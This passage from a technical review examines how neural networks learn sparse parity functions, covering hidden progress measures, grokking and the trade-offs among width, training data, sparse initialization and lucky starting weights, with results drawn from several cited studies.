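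Barak and colleagues plotted ρ for a normal run and for training on noise, and the two curves differed clearly even while the loss looked flat. Computing ρ requires only the starting and current weights, not S. They did not analyse how ρ grows or measure how accurately it predicts the remaining time.

For parities, a clear signal in ρ also provides much of the solution, because a weight that has moved much further than noise could explain is probably at a position in S. An observer may therefore be able to identify relevant bits before the network predicts the labels correctly.

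### A Fourier gap that grows

The third measurement is the Fourier gap, the margin by which the population gradient is larger on relevant bits than on irrelevant ones. Barak and colleagues computed it exactly along the training path of a sine neuron by summing over all 2^n inputs, which is feasible only for small n. In all ten runs shown, the gap was positive at initialization and grew during training. At initialization it was somewhat smaller than the majority function's gap.

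The theory does not explain this growth, because the proof for ReLU networks uses only the gradient at the starting weights. The disjoint-PolyNet cannot explain it either, because its irrelevant weights have an average gradient of zero, unlike those of a sine neuron.

A growing gap would make learning easier as training proceeds, because detecting it would take fewer examples. Ten runs with one activation function do not show that this happens in general. On longer inputs, training times grew faster than the initial power law, which suggests that any such benefit is limited or that something else outweighs it.

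### When progress is visible

The very wide networks with activation z^k are an exception to the pattern of hidden progress, because their error fell steadily from the start. With enough width and large enough batches, the training curve shows progress.

One possible reason is that a network of width 1,000 has 52,000 parameters, more than the 19,600 candidate sets, so it could learn partly by reweighting its initial features before individual neurons have identified S. But ReLU networks of the same width have as many parameters and still show a plateau, so the parameter count cannot be the whole explanation. Whatever the reason, a plateau is not inevitable when networks learn parities with gradient descent.

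### Measures built from a finished network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a stricter definition in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They required a hidden progress measure to precede the abrupt change, be causally linked to it and vary more smoothly. They studied grokking, in which a network fits its training set early but gives correct outputs for new inputs only much later.

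Nanda and colleagues' main network was a one-layer Transformer that learned to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They worked out its algorithm from the trained weights. The network represents each number as a set of angles, adds the angles using trigonometric identities, and gives the highest score to the answer c for which the waves cos(w(a + b − c)) reinforce one another across five frequencies w. Removing any one of these frequencies from the output sharply increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%.

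They turned these ablations into two measures:

- Restricted loss is the loss when the output keeps only a constant and the terms for the five frequencies. It falls as the general solution improves.
- Excluded loss is the training loss when the output keeps everything except the five frequencies. It rises as the network relies less on memorized answers.

The measures divided training into three phases. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorized the training pairs. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while training and test loss stayed flat. Test loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed the memorized solution. A working circuit therefore formed during the plateau, before test loss reflected it. A parity network trained on fresh examples differs in that it has no memorized solution to remove.

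These measures depend on hindsight even more than tracking the relevant weights does. Someone who knows the parity knows S before training starts, but the rule for modular addition does not determine which five frequencies a network will use. Nanda and colleagues could therefore compute restricted loss only after examining the trained network. They acknowledge that their measures cannot predict when the transition will happen.

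### Plateaus in small Transformers

A plateau can also appear when every training batch contains new data. In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) trained a BERT model, a Transformer that fills in hidden entries, to complete matrices. Its loss stayed flat, then dropped as the model switched from copying its input to predicting the missing entries. The patterns in its attention heads also changed to match the task.

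*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) measured such a change as it happened. In the main task, the network receives 16 numbers, copies the first, and outputs the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. Each output needs at most two inputs, so the correct attention pattern is known. The paper's attention progress measure is the share of total attention, in absolute value, that falls on the correct positions. It rose from near 0 to near 0.8, and much of the increase came before the loss dropped.

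They also tested whether attention controls the length of the plateau. Multiplying the attention on the correct positions by 10 from the start shortened training, while multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened the plateau. When they fixed the attention weights at their final values and retrained the rest of the network, the plateau largely disappeared. Fixing the other main components did not do this. This is stronger causal evidence than the parity plots, because they changed the measured quantity and observed the result. But the intervention also supplies part of the solution, much as enlarging the relevant weights would in a parity network.

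Two of their other measures need no knowledge of the solution. One is how often the network outputs the same token twice in a row, which rose to about 0.8 within 50 steps. The other is the average cosine similarity between the internal representations at different output positions, which is 1 when they all point in the same direction and reached about 0.95. Both fell again as attention improved, while the loss was still barely changing. The repetition measure had to be changed for another task, in which neighbouring outputs are never equal, so a measure that does not require the solution may still need to be adapted to the task.

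In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for intermediate results inside the network. They trained Transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition and graph search, and then fitted linear probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions that predict a given quantity from the network's internal activations. During the slow phase of training, the probes could already recover quantities such as the carry bits in addition, which they call quiet features. They argue that this goes beyond earlier work on parities and modular addition, which showed weights approaching a solution but did not show a network computing recognizable intermediate values before its predictions improved.

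Ablations gave evidence that some features play a causal role. Removing the carry from a network that had learned 16-bit addition raised its loss from 7.5 × 10^−10 to 0.031, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. Removing information about the next input bit had no effect on 16-bit addition but raised the loss to 0.79 for 32-bit addition. These networks had already solved the task, so the ablations show which features the finished solution uses, but not whether those features caused the transition. Many quiet features also became harder to detect after the transition, so a rising probe score does not necessarily mean steady progress toward the final solution.

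### Measuring progress without the solution

One objection to these studies is that a researcher who already knows the solution can nearly always find something that moves towards it. According to the interpretability review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers usually analyse the mechanism at the end of training, derive a measure from it and apply that measure to earlier checkpoints. Such a measure can show that change was gradual, but a person watching a new run could not have used it.

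| Measure | Task | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| relevant weights | parity | S |
| largest weight change | parity | starting weights and a noise baseline |
| exact Fourier gap | parity | S and all 2^n inputs |
| restricted and excluded loss | modular addition | frequencies used by the finished network |
| attention progress | sums of neighbouring numbers | correct attention pattern |
| repetition and similarity | several sequence tasks | outputs and internal representations |
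| linear probes | algorithmic tasks | intermediate values of a known algorithm |

The sum of squared weights can also be measured without knowing the solution. In the modular addition network, it fell smoothly during circuit formation, well before test loss dropped. But *ILDR* (2026), which proposes measuring how well classes separate inside the network, notes that this fall typically comes at or after the transition, which limits its use as an early sign.

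Other general measures have come from work on grokking. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments on modular arithmetic in which a measure of curvature rose sharply 600 to 1,600 steps before the network generalized. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) proposes a threshold on an entropy measure, calibrated in a short pilot run, and a formula that predicts when grokking will occur. Neither measure requires knowing the network's algorithm, but a reliable warning signal must also be absent in runs that never generalize. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) addresses this by reporting false alarms as well as lead times.

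### Forecasts made in advance

Howe's (2026) single-author preprint, *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, applied this standard most fully. Howe forecast the emergence of induction, a Transformer's ability to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Induction depends on a simpler component, an attention head that looks at the previous token. Howe trained 30 two-layer Transformers with the same settings and different random seeds, and raised an alarm when this head reached a fixed strength.

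The order of the alarms closely matched the order in which the networks acquired induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median alarm came 975 steps early, about 15% of the training time. A threshold on the training loss ranked the networks equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, so a high correlation alone is not enough for a useful forecast.

Howe then applied the rule to new runs without changing it further. His predicted intervals contained the true time in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and sparser repetition, and in 9 of 10 with a different synthetic language. The rule failed in a language where looking at the previous token was useful in itself, giving false alarms in all ten runs that he had designed so that induction could not develop. Requiring copying to improve at the same time removed these false alarms.

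The lead of 975 steps also depended on the learning rate, and halving the rate made it 2.27 times as long. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84% of the time to induction. A rule based on this proportion gave correct intervals in all five runs at a new learning rate.

These are real forecasts, but they depend on knowing which component comes first. Howe's attempt to forecast without that knowledge was less successful. In his grokking experiments, a spectral measure that used no labels initially gave a warning 34,200 steps early. In a confirmation test, however, it gave false alarms and responded mainly to his changes to the training procedure.

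For parities, the largest weight change is the natural candidate for a forecast, because computing it doesn't require knowing S or a precursor in advance. Barak and colleagues did not test it as a forecast. Such a test would need an alarm threshold fixed before training, runs with random labels, and a check of whether the alarm still works when n, k or the learning rate changes.

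## Trading width, data, training time and luck

A wide network contains many neurons that could find the hidden bits, but with fresh examples at every step, extra width speeds up learning far less than proportionally. On a small fixed training set, however, width can determine whether the network learns the parity at all.

### Width with fresh examples

Barak and colleagues trained two-layer networks with widths from 1 to 3 million on parities with k = 3 and n = 30, 40 and 50. They used batches of 128 and ran each setting 1,000 times. In a random search with one guess per neuron, 3 million neurons would make about 150 guesses per candidate set in the first step for n = 50. The measured convergence times levelled off instead. (Networks with one or two neurons cannot represent a product of three bits, so they counted as converged at 55% accuracy.)

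Extra width made very slow runs rarer. A narrow network sometimes starts from weights that make learning slow, but a wide one nearly always has some neurons with better initial weights.

The Fourier gap may explain why the typical time hardly changes. With random-sign starting weights, the gradient entries have the same sizes in every neuron, so an added neuron detects S no sooner than the others. Uniform or normal starting weights give neurons different gaps, but each neuron still responds to all n bits, and a lucky draw apparently makes its gap only modestly larger.

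### What changes with a fixed training set

In online training, a learner with a weak signal can average out the noise by taking more steps. With a fixed set of m examples, each pass repeats the same sampling errors. While the weights are near their starting values, an error that pushes an irrelevant weight upwards does so on every pass, so it accumulates as fast as the true signal.

For n = 51 and k = 4, the gap in the gradient of a neuron with equal starting weights is 0.00107. With 10,000 examples, the error in each entry is about 0.01, nearly ten times as large, and more passes over the same examples do not reduce it. Copies of the same neuron would not help either, because they would all have the same misleading gradient, so the network needs neurons with a larger gap.

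The four-resource lower bound allows such an exchange, since a larger network can make up for less precise gradients. Edelman and colleagues achieved it with a sparse initialization, in which each neuron starts with s randomly chosen weights equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. All weights can change during training, so the network need not remain sparse.

### Starting with more than k weights

A sparse neuron initially responds to only s bits, so s takes the place of n in the majority formula. If those s bits include all of S, the neuron has a larger gap than a dense one. The table gives the exact values for n = 51 and k = 4.

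| nonzero starting weights s | chance that they cover S | gap in the gradient | 1/gap² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1 | 0.00107 | 869,000 |
| 25 | 1 in 20 | 0.0030 | 111,000 |
| 17 | 1 in 105 | 0.0050 | 39,400 |

Neurons that cover S are the lottery-ticket neurons in this setting, a name taken from Frankle and Carbin's 2018 hypothesis that large networks contain small subnetworks whose starting weights happen to suit training. A single sparse neuron is unlikely to cover S, but a wider network is more likely to contain at least one that does.

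Edelman and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem for even k and two-layer ReLU networks. Gradient descent on a fixed training set reaches a loss of at most ε, with probability 0.99, if the following conditions hold, up to constants that depend on k:

- s is odd and at least of order 1/ε²;
- the width is (n/s)^k;
- the training set has s^(k−1)·n²·log n examples;
- the number of steps is of order 1/ε², whatever n is.

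The proof follows the same plan as the one for dense networks. The first step again replaces the hidden weights by a multiple of the gradient, and the result depends on how many relevant bits a neuron covers:

- If it covers all of S, its relevant weights become 1/(2k) in size. Its other starting weights shrink to at most 2/s.
- If it misses one relevant bit, its average gradient is zero except on the missing bit.
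- If it misses two or more, its average gradient is zero everywhere, because at least one missing bit remains in every product and averages to zero.

The offsets are negative and large enough to switch off every neuron that does not cover S, whatever the input. Training then fits only the output weights, using the same examples. The remaining neurons still have about s small irrelevant weights, whose combined noise is of order 1/√s. To keep that noise below ε, s must be at least of order 1/ε².

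Reducing s therefore requires more width but less data. The chance of covering all k bits falls as s^k, while the number of examples needed falls only as s^(k−1). At k = 4, cutting s tenfold makes the required width 10,000 times as large and the training set a thousandth of the size. The product of width and examples rises tenfold, so the exchange makes sense only when data are scarcer than computation.

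At one extreme, s is proportional to n, the width does not depend on n, and the training set needs about n^(k+1) examples. At the other, s is constant, about n² log n examples are enough, and the width grows like n^k. The factor n² comes from sampling errors in all n weights, which can add up in a neuron's output. Edelman and colleagues note that setting small gradient entries to zero would remove this factor, so the number of examples needed would grow only logarithmically with n when s is constant.

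### Starting with fewer than k weights

A neuron can also benefit from starting with only part of S. Suppose k = 4 and a neuron has weight 1 on two relevant bits and tiny weights on all the others. When those two bits have opposite signs, they cancel in the weighted sum, and the tiny weights determine whether the neuron is active. Their product is then −1, so the label is minus the product of the other two relevant bits, which is a parity of two bits instead of four. When the two bits agree, they determine whether the neuron is active, and the label averages to zero over the other bits.

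For n = 51, the gap for this neuron is 0.028, so 1/gap² is about 1,270, compared with 869,000 for a dense neuron. The chance that both large weights fall on relevant bits is 6 in 1,275, or about 1 in 212. A neuron with 17 weights is about twice as likely to cover all four relevant bits, but it needs about 30 times as many examples.

The general result of Edelman and colleagues, for even s and k with s < k, requires a width of about (n/k)^s and about (n/k)^(k−s−1) examples. Each additional correct starting weight makes a lucky neuron rarer by a factor of about n/k and reduces the data it needs by the same factor. The product of width and examples is therefore about (n/k)^(k−1) for every such s.

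This theorem is weaker than the one for larger s. It covers a single gradient step that sets small entries to zero, and it guarantees only that some subnetwork then approximates the parity. The formal version guarantees a correlation with the label of nearly ½, compared with 1 for a perfect predictor. A proof for the whole network would have to show how weight decay removes the large starting weights on irrelevant bits without destroying the good neurons. Edelman and colleagues believe this happens reliably, based on their experiments.

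Their theorems also leave out the case where s is about equal to k. If k is known, a network of width about n^k, up to logarithms, would probably contain neurons whose starting weights are on exactly the right bits. Training would only have to select those neurons, but no one has proved that it can do so with few examples.

### How width improves the odds

The chance of a lucky start explains why success should depend so strongly on width. For k = 3 and s = 2, a neuron has both weights on relevant bits with probability 3/(n choose 2). The table shows the chance that a network contains at least one such neuron.

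| width | n = 50 | n = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 6.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 49% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

One lucky neuron cannot compute the parity alone, so a network may need to be wider than the widths in the table to learn it. Another way to get a lucky neuron is to restart a narrow network many times. For n = 50, a network of width 10 has a lucky neuron about once in 41 attempts, and those attempts use about as many neurons in total as one network of width 410.

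For k = 3, the signal is also very strong. When the neuron's two bits cancel, any small nonzero offset determines whether it is active. As a result, its gradient entry for the third relevant bit averages ¼ in size, and the entries for all other bits average zero. The ¼ does not depend on n, so a few hundred examples are enough to make that entry stand out even among 300.

### The success frontier

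Edelman and colleagues tested how width, data, training time and luck trade off in about 200,000 training runs. Their two-layer ReLU networks had widths from 10 to 100,000 and learned parities with k = 3 and k = 4, for n from 50 to 300. The training sets contained from 100 to a million examples, and some further runs used fresh examples throughout. They ran each combination 50 times, both with standard dense starting weights and with sparse ones (s = 2). A run succeeded if the network's error on 10,000 new inputs fell to 10% or less within 100,000 steps.

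All runs used batches of 32, a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.01. These values came from a coarse search for the shortest convergence time at n = 200, k = 3 and width 10,000. Other values might therefore succeed at some of the points where these failed.

Networks trained on fewer examples must be wider to succeed. Edelman and colleagues call the boundary between the combinations of width and training-set size that succeed and those that fail the success frontier. At some training-set sizes, widening the network was enough to raise the success rate from 0% to 100%. For n = 100, k = 4 and 2,000 examples, networks of two neighbouring widths succeeded in 98% and 96% of runs, although there are 3.9 million possible sets of four relevant bits. For a single dense neuron at n = 101, 1/gap² is about 6.6 million, more than 3,000 times the number of examples these networks had.

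The success took a lot of computation. At n = 100, a network of width 100,000 has 10.2 million parameters, more than the number of candidate sets, so the lower bound would not rule out success even after one step. The experiment supports the idea that extra width can make up for less data, but Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the grid is too coarse to estimate how the smallest workable training set grows with n, k or width.

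Width also shortened training on fixed data. At the edge of the frontier, learning took far more steps, and networks often showed grokking.

Sparse starting weights enlarged the successful region, most clearly at larger n, where standard weights stopped working. In smaller searches, s = 2 worked best for networks of width 1,000 or more. Edelman and colleagues say that they do not fully understand why. The strong signal on the third bit is a plausible reason when k = 3, but not when k = 4. In that case, with two weights of 1 and the rest exactly zero, the part of the average first gradient that comes from the labels is zero everywhere. The theorem avoids this problem by making the other weights tiny. The experiments started them at zero, so the networks presumably found the signal only after training had moved some of them.

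### Why capacity bounds suggest the opposite

Classical learning theory measures the capacity of a model class, roughly how many different labellings of the data its members can fit. A uniform convergence bound limits the gap between training and test error for every function in the class at once. This limit grows with capacity and shrinks with the number of examples. A network with 10.2 million parameters can typically fit any labelling of 2,000 training examples, so a bound of this kind guarantees nothing about its test error. The bound also becomes weaker as the network gets wider.

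In the parity experiments, success rates rose with width in every setting, apart from dips small enough to be chance. This does not refute the bounds, which only limit how high the test error can be. But anyone who used them to choose a network would pick a narrow one, and narrow networks failed on these small training sets.

The bounds don't account for how training chooses among the functions that fit the data. Extra neurons add ways to memorize the labels, but they also make it more likely that some neurons start with weights from which gradient descent can find the parity. Weight decay can then shrink the neurons that contribute nothing. This works well for sparse parities because a few neurons can compute the parity, so the extra width helps only in finding the solution.

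### Which neurons do the work

To test the lottery-ticket account more directly, Edelman and colleagues trained a network of width 100 on a (50, 5)-parity, with two nonzero starting weights per neuron. After training, they kept only the five neurons with the largest weights, reset them to their starting values and trained them alone. The small network began with poor accuracy but improved quickly, for several random orders of the data. Most networks of the same size with new random starting weights did not.

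This confirms that starting weights matter and that a handful of neurons can be enough to solve the task. However, the run used only fresh examples, so it gives little evidence of how many examples lucky neurons save. In a typical run, the five neurons can't all have started with both weights on relevant bits. Only 10 of the 1,225 possible pairs are entirely relevant, so a network of 100 neurons has fewer than one such neuron on average, and about 18 with one relevant weight. Some of the luck must therefore come from partly correct starting weights, or from favourable signs and offsets.

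### When more data hurt

Greater width never clearly hurt in these experiments, but extra data sometimes did. At some widths, networks began to succeed as the training set grew, failed with more examples, and succeeded again with very large sets or fresh data. Edelman and colleagues compare this to double descent, in which error falls, rises and falls again as the model or dataset grows. Median convergence time also increased in the range where more data hurt. Since every run stopped after 100,000 steps, some of the networks that failed may still have been learning.

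The effect disappeared at larger widths. Sparse starting weights reduced it but did not remove it, and it remained at n = 200 and k = 3. The positions of the transitions also moved with the weight decay. Edelman and colleagues do not offer an explanation. The chance imbalances that Liu and colleagues found in small samples may be part of the cause, because they speed up learning and weaken as the sample grows. That would explain the first decline, and the better gradient estimates from very large samples would explain the recovery. Nobody has tested this explanation on the frontier.

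### Transfer to tabular data

Sparse parities resemble some practical problems in which each column of a table has its own meaning and only a few columns matter. Random forests, which average many decision trees, often outperform neural networks on such data. In 2022, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux assembled a benchmark to study this difference and named three likely causes:

- the individual columns matter, so mixing them together loses useful structure;
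- many columns carry no information about the label;
- the label can change abruptly with the input.

All three are true of sparse parities. Edelman and colleagues tested whether wide networks with sparse starting weights would also do better on this benchmark, using its 16 classification tasks with numerical columns, which come from fields such as finance, health care and physics. The networks had one to three hidden layers, mostly of 100 to 30,000 neurons, and started with either dense weights or just 2 or 4 nonzero weights per neuron. To study small datasets, they also trained on random fractions of each training set, down to 0.1%, with 100 trials per setting.

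Wider networks nearly always had lower test error. Sparse starting weights helped on some tasks, especially with little data, and two weights almost always did better than four. Networks with a single hidden layer, the kind the parity theorems cover, were nearly always worse than deeper ones.

The comparison with random forests is less favourable. The table shows how often the best network and the best forest each had the lower reported median test error.

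| training data used | network better | random forest better | equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| 10% | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| 1% | 2 | 14 | 0 |

Many of these differences are under one percentage point, too small to mean much individually. Still, the forests' advantage grows as the datasets shrink, although the parity results would suggest that wide sparse networks gain most on small datasets. Width and sparse starting weights improved networks on small datasets, but usually not enough to beat forests.

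The exceptions vary widely. On a forest cover task with 566,602 examples, the best network had 6.3% error with all the data, and the best random forest had 19.1%. On a task with 420 columns and only 3,434 examples, the network had lower error at all three training set sizes, with 19.5% against 22.2% on the full data. This task is the closest to the parity setting because it has many columns and few examples, but it is only one case out of 16.

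Edelman and colleagues call the tabular experiments preliminary and note that networks and trees are hard to compare fairly. The networks all used one learning rate and 100 passes over the data. The comparison included random forests but not boosted trees, which had the lowest error on most of the 16 tasks in the earlier benchmark. The results support trying sparse starting weights as an easy change to a standard network, but they do not establish that the mechanism from parities, a parallel search among lucky neurons, causes the improvement on real tables.

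### Width, precision and the number of steps

The number of neurons in a wide network can overstate how much information they provide, because 10,000 copies of one neuron provide no more than a single neuron does. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) instead uses effective width, the number of independent functions needed to approximate the outputs of all hidden neurons to a chosen accuracy.

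Their lower bound concerns learners that receive every gradient entry with an error of up to τ and cannot change the hidden weights when all the entries they receive are zero. If the initial effective width is too small, an adversary can hide the signal of some parity completely, and the hidden layer never moves. For parities, the critical effective width is about

n^(k−1)·τ²,

up to logarithms and factors that depend on k. This formula counts neurons that differ only in the signs of their weights as the same, since those signs do not change the size of a parity's signal. Without that adjustment, the proven minimum is lower by a factor of n. Singh and colleagues conjecture that the larger figure applies to ordinary training, because a network would need finely tuned weights to exploit the difference.

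The matching upper bound uses neurons that the earlier theorem discards. A sparse neuron that covers all but one of the relevant bits receives a gradient signal on the missing bit. Singh and colleagues choose about (n/s)^(k−1)·log n groups of s bits, one for each neuron, so that for every possible S and every bit in it, some group contains the other k − 1. The gradients of all the neurons from a single round, taken together, then identify S. Because a group needs to contain only k − 1 of the relevant bits, cutting s tenfold at k = 4 multiplies the width by 1,000 instead of 10,000, and the number of examples still falls by a factor of 1,000.

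At constant precision, a width of order n^(k−1) is enough for one round. The network can have one neuron for each possible set of k − 1 bits, and the neuron that holds most of the answer reveals the last bit. For n = 50 and k = 3, this takes 1,225 neurons, one per pair. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, it takes about 2.7 × 10^21, so a single parallel round can replace a long training run only on small problems. With N examples, τ² is about 1/N, and the exchange becomes

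N × (effective width) ≈ n^(k−1).

The other factor of n in the statistical query bound comes from the n input weights of each neuron, as in the sign-SGD result of Kou and colleagues.

The one-round learner is a designed procedure with its own rule for reading the gradients. To connect the formula to ordinary training, Singh and colleagues assume that successive steps on fresh data add information as if the weights had not moved. Under this assumption, the number of training steps replaces the number of examples in the formula, and a network with a small effective width needs more steps. The formula gives a minimum, so it is consistent with the experiments on networks of up to 3 million neurons, where training did not speed up in proportion to width.

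They tested this prediction for k = 3 and n = 5, 7, 9 and 11 by summing an estimate of the effective width over the training steps until the network reached a given accuracy. The total grew roughly like n², as predicted. But n² increases less than fivefold over this range, and the largest problem has only 165 candidate sets, so it is hard to tell n² from a nearby power using these data. The estimate is also an upper bound on the effective width and may be well above it.

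In a separate experiment with n = 10 and k = 3, the time to fit the training data kept falling as the effective width grew, but the shortest time to predict new inputs correctly stopped falling and then rose. The theory's explanation is that when the effective width is well below the number of training examples, the starting features can fit the labels only with very large output weights. Once the effective width is about equal to that number, the output layer may be able to fit every label before the hidden layer has found S, and Singh and colleagues suspect that this removes most of the error signal that would otherwise train the hidden layer. Runs with stronger weight decay stayed closest to the predicted minimum.

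Edelman and colleagues saw no such drawback. The two experiments are hard to compare directly, since Edelman and colleagues varied the number of neurons at a fixed weight decay, while the runs with n = 10 differed in the scale of their starting weights and in weight decay.

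## Delayed generalization on small training sets

Grokking is a long delay between fitting the training set and predicting new inputs correctly. On sparse parities, it appears when the training set is small, but not too small.

### Three outcomes as the training set shrinks

Barak and colleagues trained a ReLU network of width 100 on fixed training sets, using the hinge loss, batches of 32 and a learning rate of 0.1. They varied only the number of examples m and the strength of weight decay. As m shrank, they saw three outcomes:

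- With many examples, training and test error fell together.
- With fewer, training error reached zero early, while test error stayed flat for a long time before it also fell to zero.
- With too few, the network never learned the parity.

Networks still learned the parity with far fewer than n^k training examples. Stronger weight decay widened the range of training set sizes m at which they eventually learned it, but training failed at the largest weight decay values.

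### Why weight decay helps and then blocks training

Once the hinge loss is zero on every training example, its gradient is zero too, so without weight decay the weights stop moving, whether or not the network has found S. Weight decay shrinks the weights until the margins on some examples fall below 1, and those examples produce gradients again. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.01, a weight that receives no other gradient halves in about 700 steps.

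Weight decay also affects which solution training favours. In its usual form, a weight decay of λ adds λ/2 times the sum of squared weights to the loss. For k = 3, a network can compute the parity with eight neurons, one for each pattern p of the relevant bits. Each neuron computes σ(p·x − 1), which is 2 on its own pattern and 0 on the other seven, and its output weight is +½ or −½. If each neuron is rescaled so that its input weights, including the bias, have the same norm as its output weight, its squared weights sum to 2, for a total of 16 across the network.

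The total size of the weights needed to compute the parity doesn't depend on the input length n or the number of training examples m. The weights needed to fit the training set in some other way can only grow with m, because each new example adds a condition to satisfy. With enough examples, the parity fits the data with the smallest weights, but with very few, some wrong function fits it with smaller ones, and weight decay then pulls the network away from the parity.

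The same arithmetic sets an upper limit on λ. A network with all weights at zero has a loss of 1 and no penalty, while the eight-neuron network has a loss of 0 and a penalty of 8λ. Above λ = 1/8, the zero network is the better minimum.

Training can fail well below this limit, because the relevant weights have to grow from small starting values. In the disjoint-PolyNet, weight decay changes the growth rate of a relevant weight to

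v^(k−1) − λv,

so the weight grows only if v^(k−2) is larger than λ. When all relevant weights start at 0.1, learning stops for k = 3 if λ exceeds 0.1, and for k = 4 if it exceeds 0.01.

A sweep on modular addition found the same pattern. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs for each value of λ:

| λ | runs that grokked | average steps to grok |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | none |
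| 0.1 | 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 4,900 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 2,100 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 43,667 |
| 5.0 | 0 | none |

The paper's theory predicts a delay proportional to 1/λ, apart from a correction for how far the weights shrink. Between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1, the delay fell sixfold rather than tenfold, and the correction did not fully explain the gap. If the delay grows roughly like 1/λ, the runs at λ = 0.01 would have needed around 100,000 steps, so some of the runs that failed at low λ may have been too short.

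### Two kinds of plateau

The flat test curve in grokking and the plateau in online training have different causes, though they look alike. In online training, the error on each fresh batch, measured before the update, estimates the test error, so both stay at chance. Most examples still produce large gradients, but noise hides the signal from S.

In grokking, training error has already reached zero while test error remains high. The gradients from the training set have become small or intermittent, and much of the remaining change in the weights comes from weight decay. Plotting training error alongside test error distinguishes grokking from a plateau in which both errors stay high.

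A fixed training set does not guarantee delayed generalization. Paren's Transformers could not fit 80,000 training examples in 10,000 steps, and their plateau was the kind seen in online training.

### A dense subnetwork and a sparse one

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, looked for the neurons responsible for each phase of grokking. They trained ReLU networks of width 1,000 on a (40, 3)-parity with 1,000 examples, weight decay of 0.01 and five random seeds. Each network has 42,000 parameters, so it can easily fit the training labels without finding the three relevant bits.

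At each stage of training, they ranked the hidden neurons by the size of their input weights and removed the smallest. The active subnetwork is the smallest set of remaining neurons that gives the same prediction as the full network on every input in a chosen dataset. It was large until the test error dropped, when it shrank by orders of magnitude, to 6 neurons in three runs and 8 in the other two. They could follow this change using only the training data, but it gave no early warning because it coincided with the drop in test error.

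They then traced the final neurons back through training and compared them with all the others, and with a random group of the same size. They measured two things:

- The average size of the neurons' weights was similar in all three groups until shortly before the transition. The final neurons then grew rapidly while most of the others shrank.
- Faithfulness is the share of test inputs on which a group of neurons, used alone, agrees with the full network. It rose to 100% for the final neurons at the transition and fell for the rest.

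Merrill and colleagues conclude that two largely separate subnetworks compete. A dense one fits the training set and determines the early predictions, and a sparse one determines the predictions once its weights have grown. They saw the same pattern with a weight decay of 0.001 and with k = 4.

The final neurons were selected for having the largest weights, so their weights were bound to have grown relative to the rest. The timing of this growth is better evidence, because the selection did not require it to begin just before the test error fell. The test set had only 100 inputs, so near chance the accuracy in one run has a random error of about five percentage points, and a small early advantage over guessing would have been hard to see.

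"Memorizing" may also be too strong a word for the dense subnetwork. Merrill and colleagues trained a Transformer on modular addition and found that, before grokking, its accuracy on new pairs was above chance. This accuracy matched the share of pairs (a, b) for which the training set contained (b, a), so the network had apparently learned that order does not matter in addition. On modular division, where order does matter, accuracy before grokking was near zero.

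The final sizes suggest how the sparse subnetwork works. Eight is the number of neurons in the design with one neuron per pattern, and Merrill and colleagues also construct a network with six. A four-neuron network exists too, which uses only the sum X of the relevant bits:

1 + 2σ(X − 1) − σ(X + 1) − σ(−X − 1).

Their networks did not find it, possibly because its squared weights add up to 18 after rescaling, compared with 16 for the eight-neuron design. Weight decay penalizes the size of the weights, not the number of neurons. But the match in sizes is indirect evidence, and Merrill and colleagues call their interpretation speculative.

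### Why these neurons and why so late

The lottery-ticket account concerns which neurons form the final subnetwork, and the competition account concerns when they take over. When n = 40 and k = 3, a neuron with equal starting weights needs on the order of 30,000 examples to detect S, even with the best offset. The training set had 1,000 examples, so only neurons that happened to start with unusually favourable weights are likely to have found the signal. That fits a final subnetwork of six or eight neurons out of 1,000.

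The similar weight sizes early in training do not contradict this, because a lucky neuron is one whose weights favour the relevant bits, and the total size of those weights can be ordinary. Merrill and colleagues did not track the weights on S separately. They also did not reset the final neurons to their starting weights and retrain them alone, as Edelman and colleagues did for a network trained on fresh examples.

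Another explanation is that grokking is a change from lazy to rich training. A network in the lazy phase fits the data with nearly the same features it started with, then changes those features in the rich phase. Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, summarizes work by Kumar and co-authors (2024), who observed delayed generalization when the starting features suit the task poorly and the training set is of intermediate size.

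Parities suit this explanation well. For n = 40 and k = 3, there are 9,880 possible sets of relevant bits. By the counting argument for kernels, a predictor with fixed features and 1,000 training examples has a squared error, averaged over these parities, of at least 1 − 1,000/9,880, or about 0.90. Always answering zero gives an error of 1. A dense subnetwork that stays close to its starting features can therefore fit the training set but can't learn the parity.

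Kumar and co-authors observed grokking without weight decay, so grokking does not always require the weights to shrink. With the hinge loss, however, something has to keep the weights moving once every training output exceeds 1. Whether a network needs weight decay to escape the plateau may therefore depend on the loss.

The dense subnetwork does not always disappear either. Leon also describes a 2023 study by Xu and co-authors of a noisy XOR problem, in which the inputs form four clusters and some training labels are wrong. The network first fitted all the labels, including the wrong ones, while its accuracy on clean test data stayed near chance. Later it classified new inputs almost optimally but still reproduced the wrong training labels. Memorization and the general rule can therefore coexist when fitting the training set requires both. On clean parities, the rule fits every example,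 so weight decay can remove the weights that memorize.

### What sets the length of the delay

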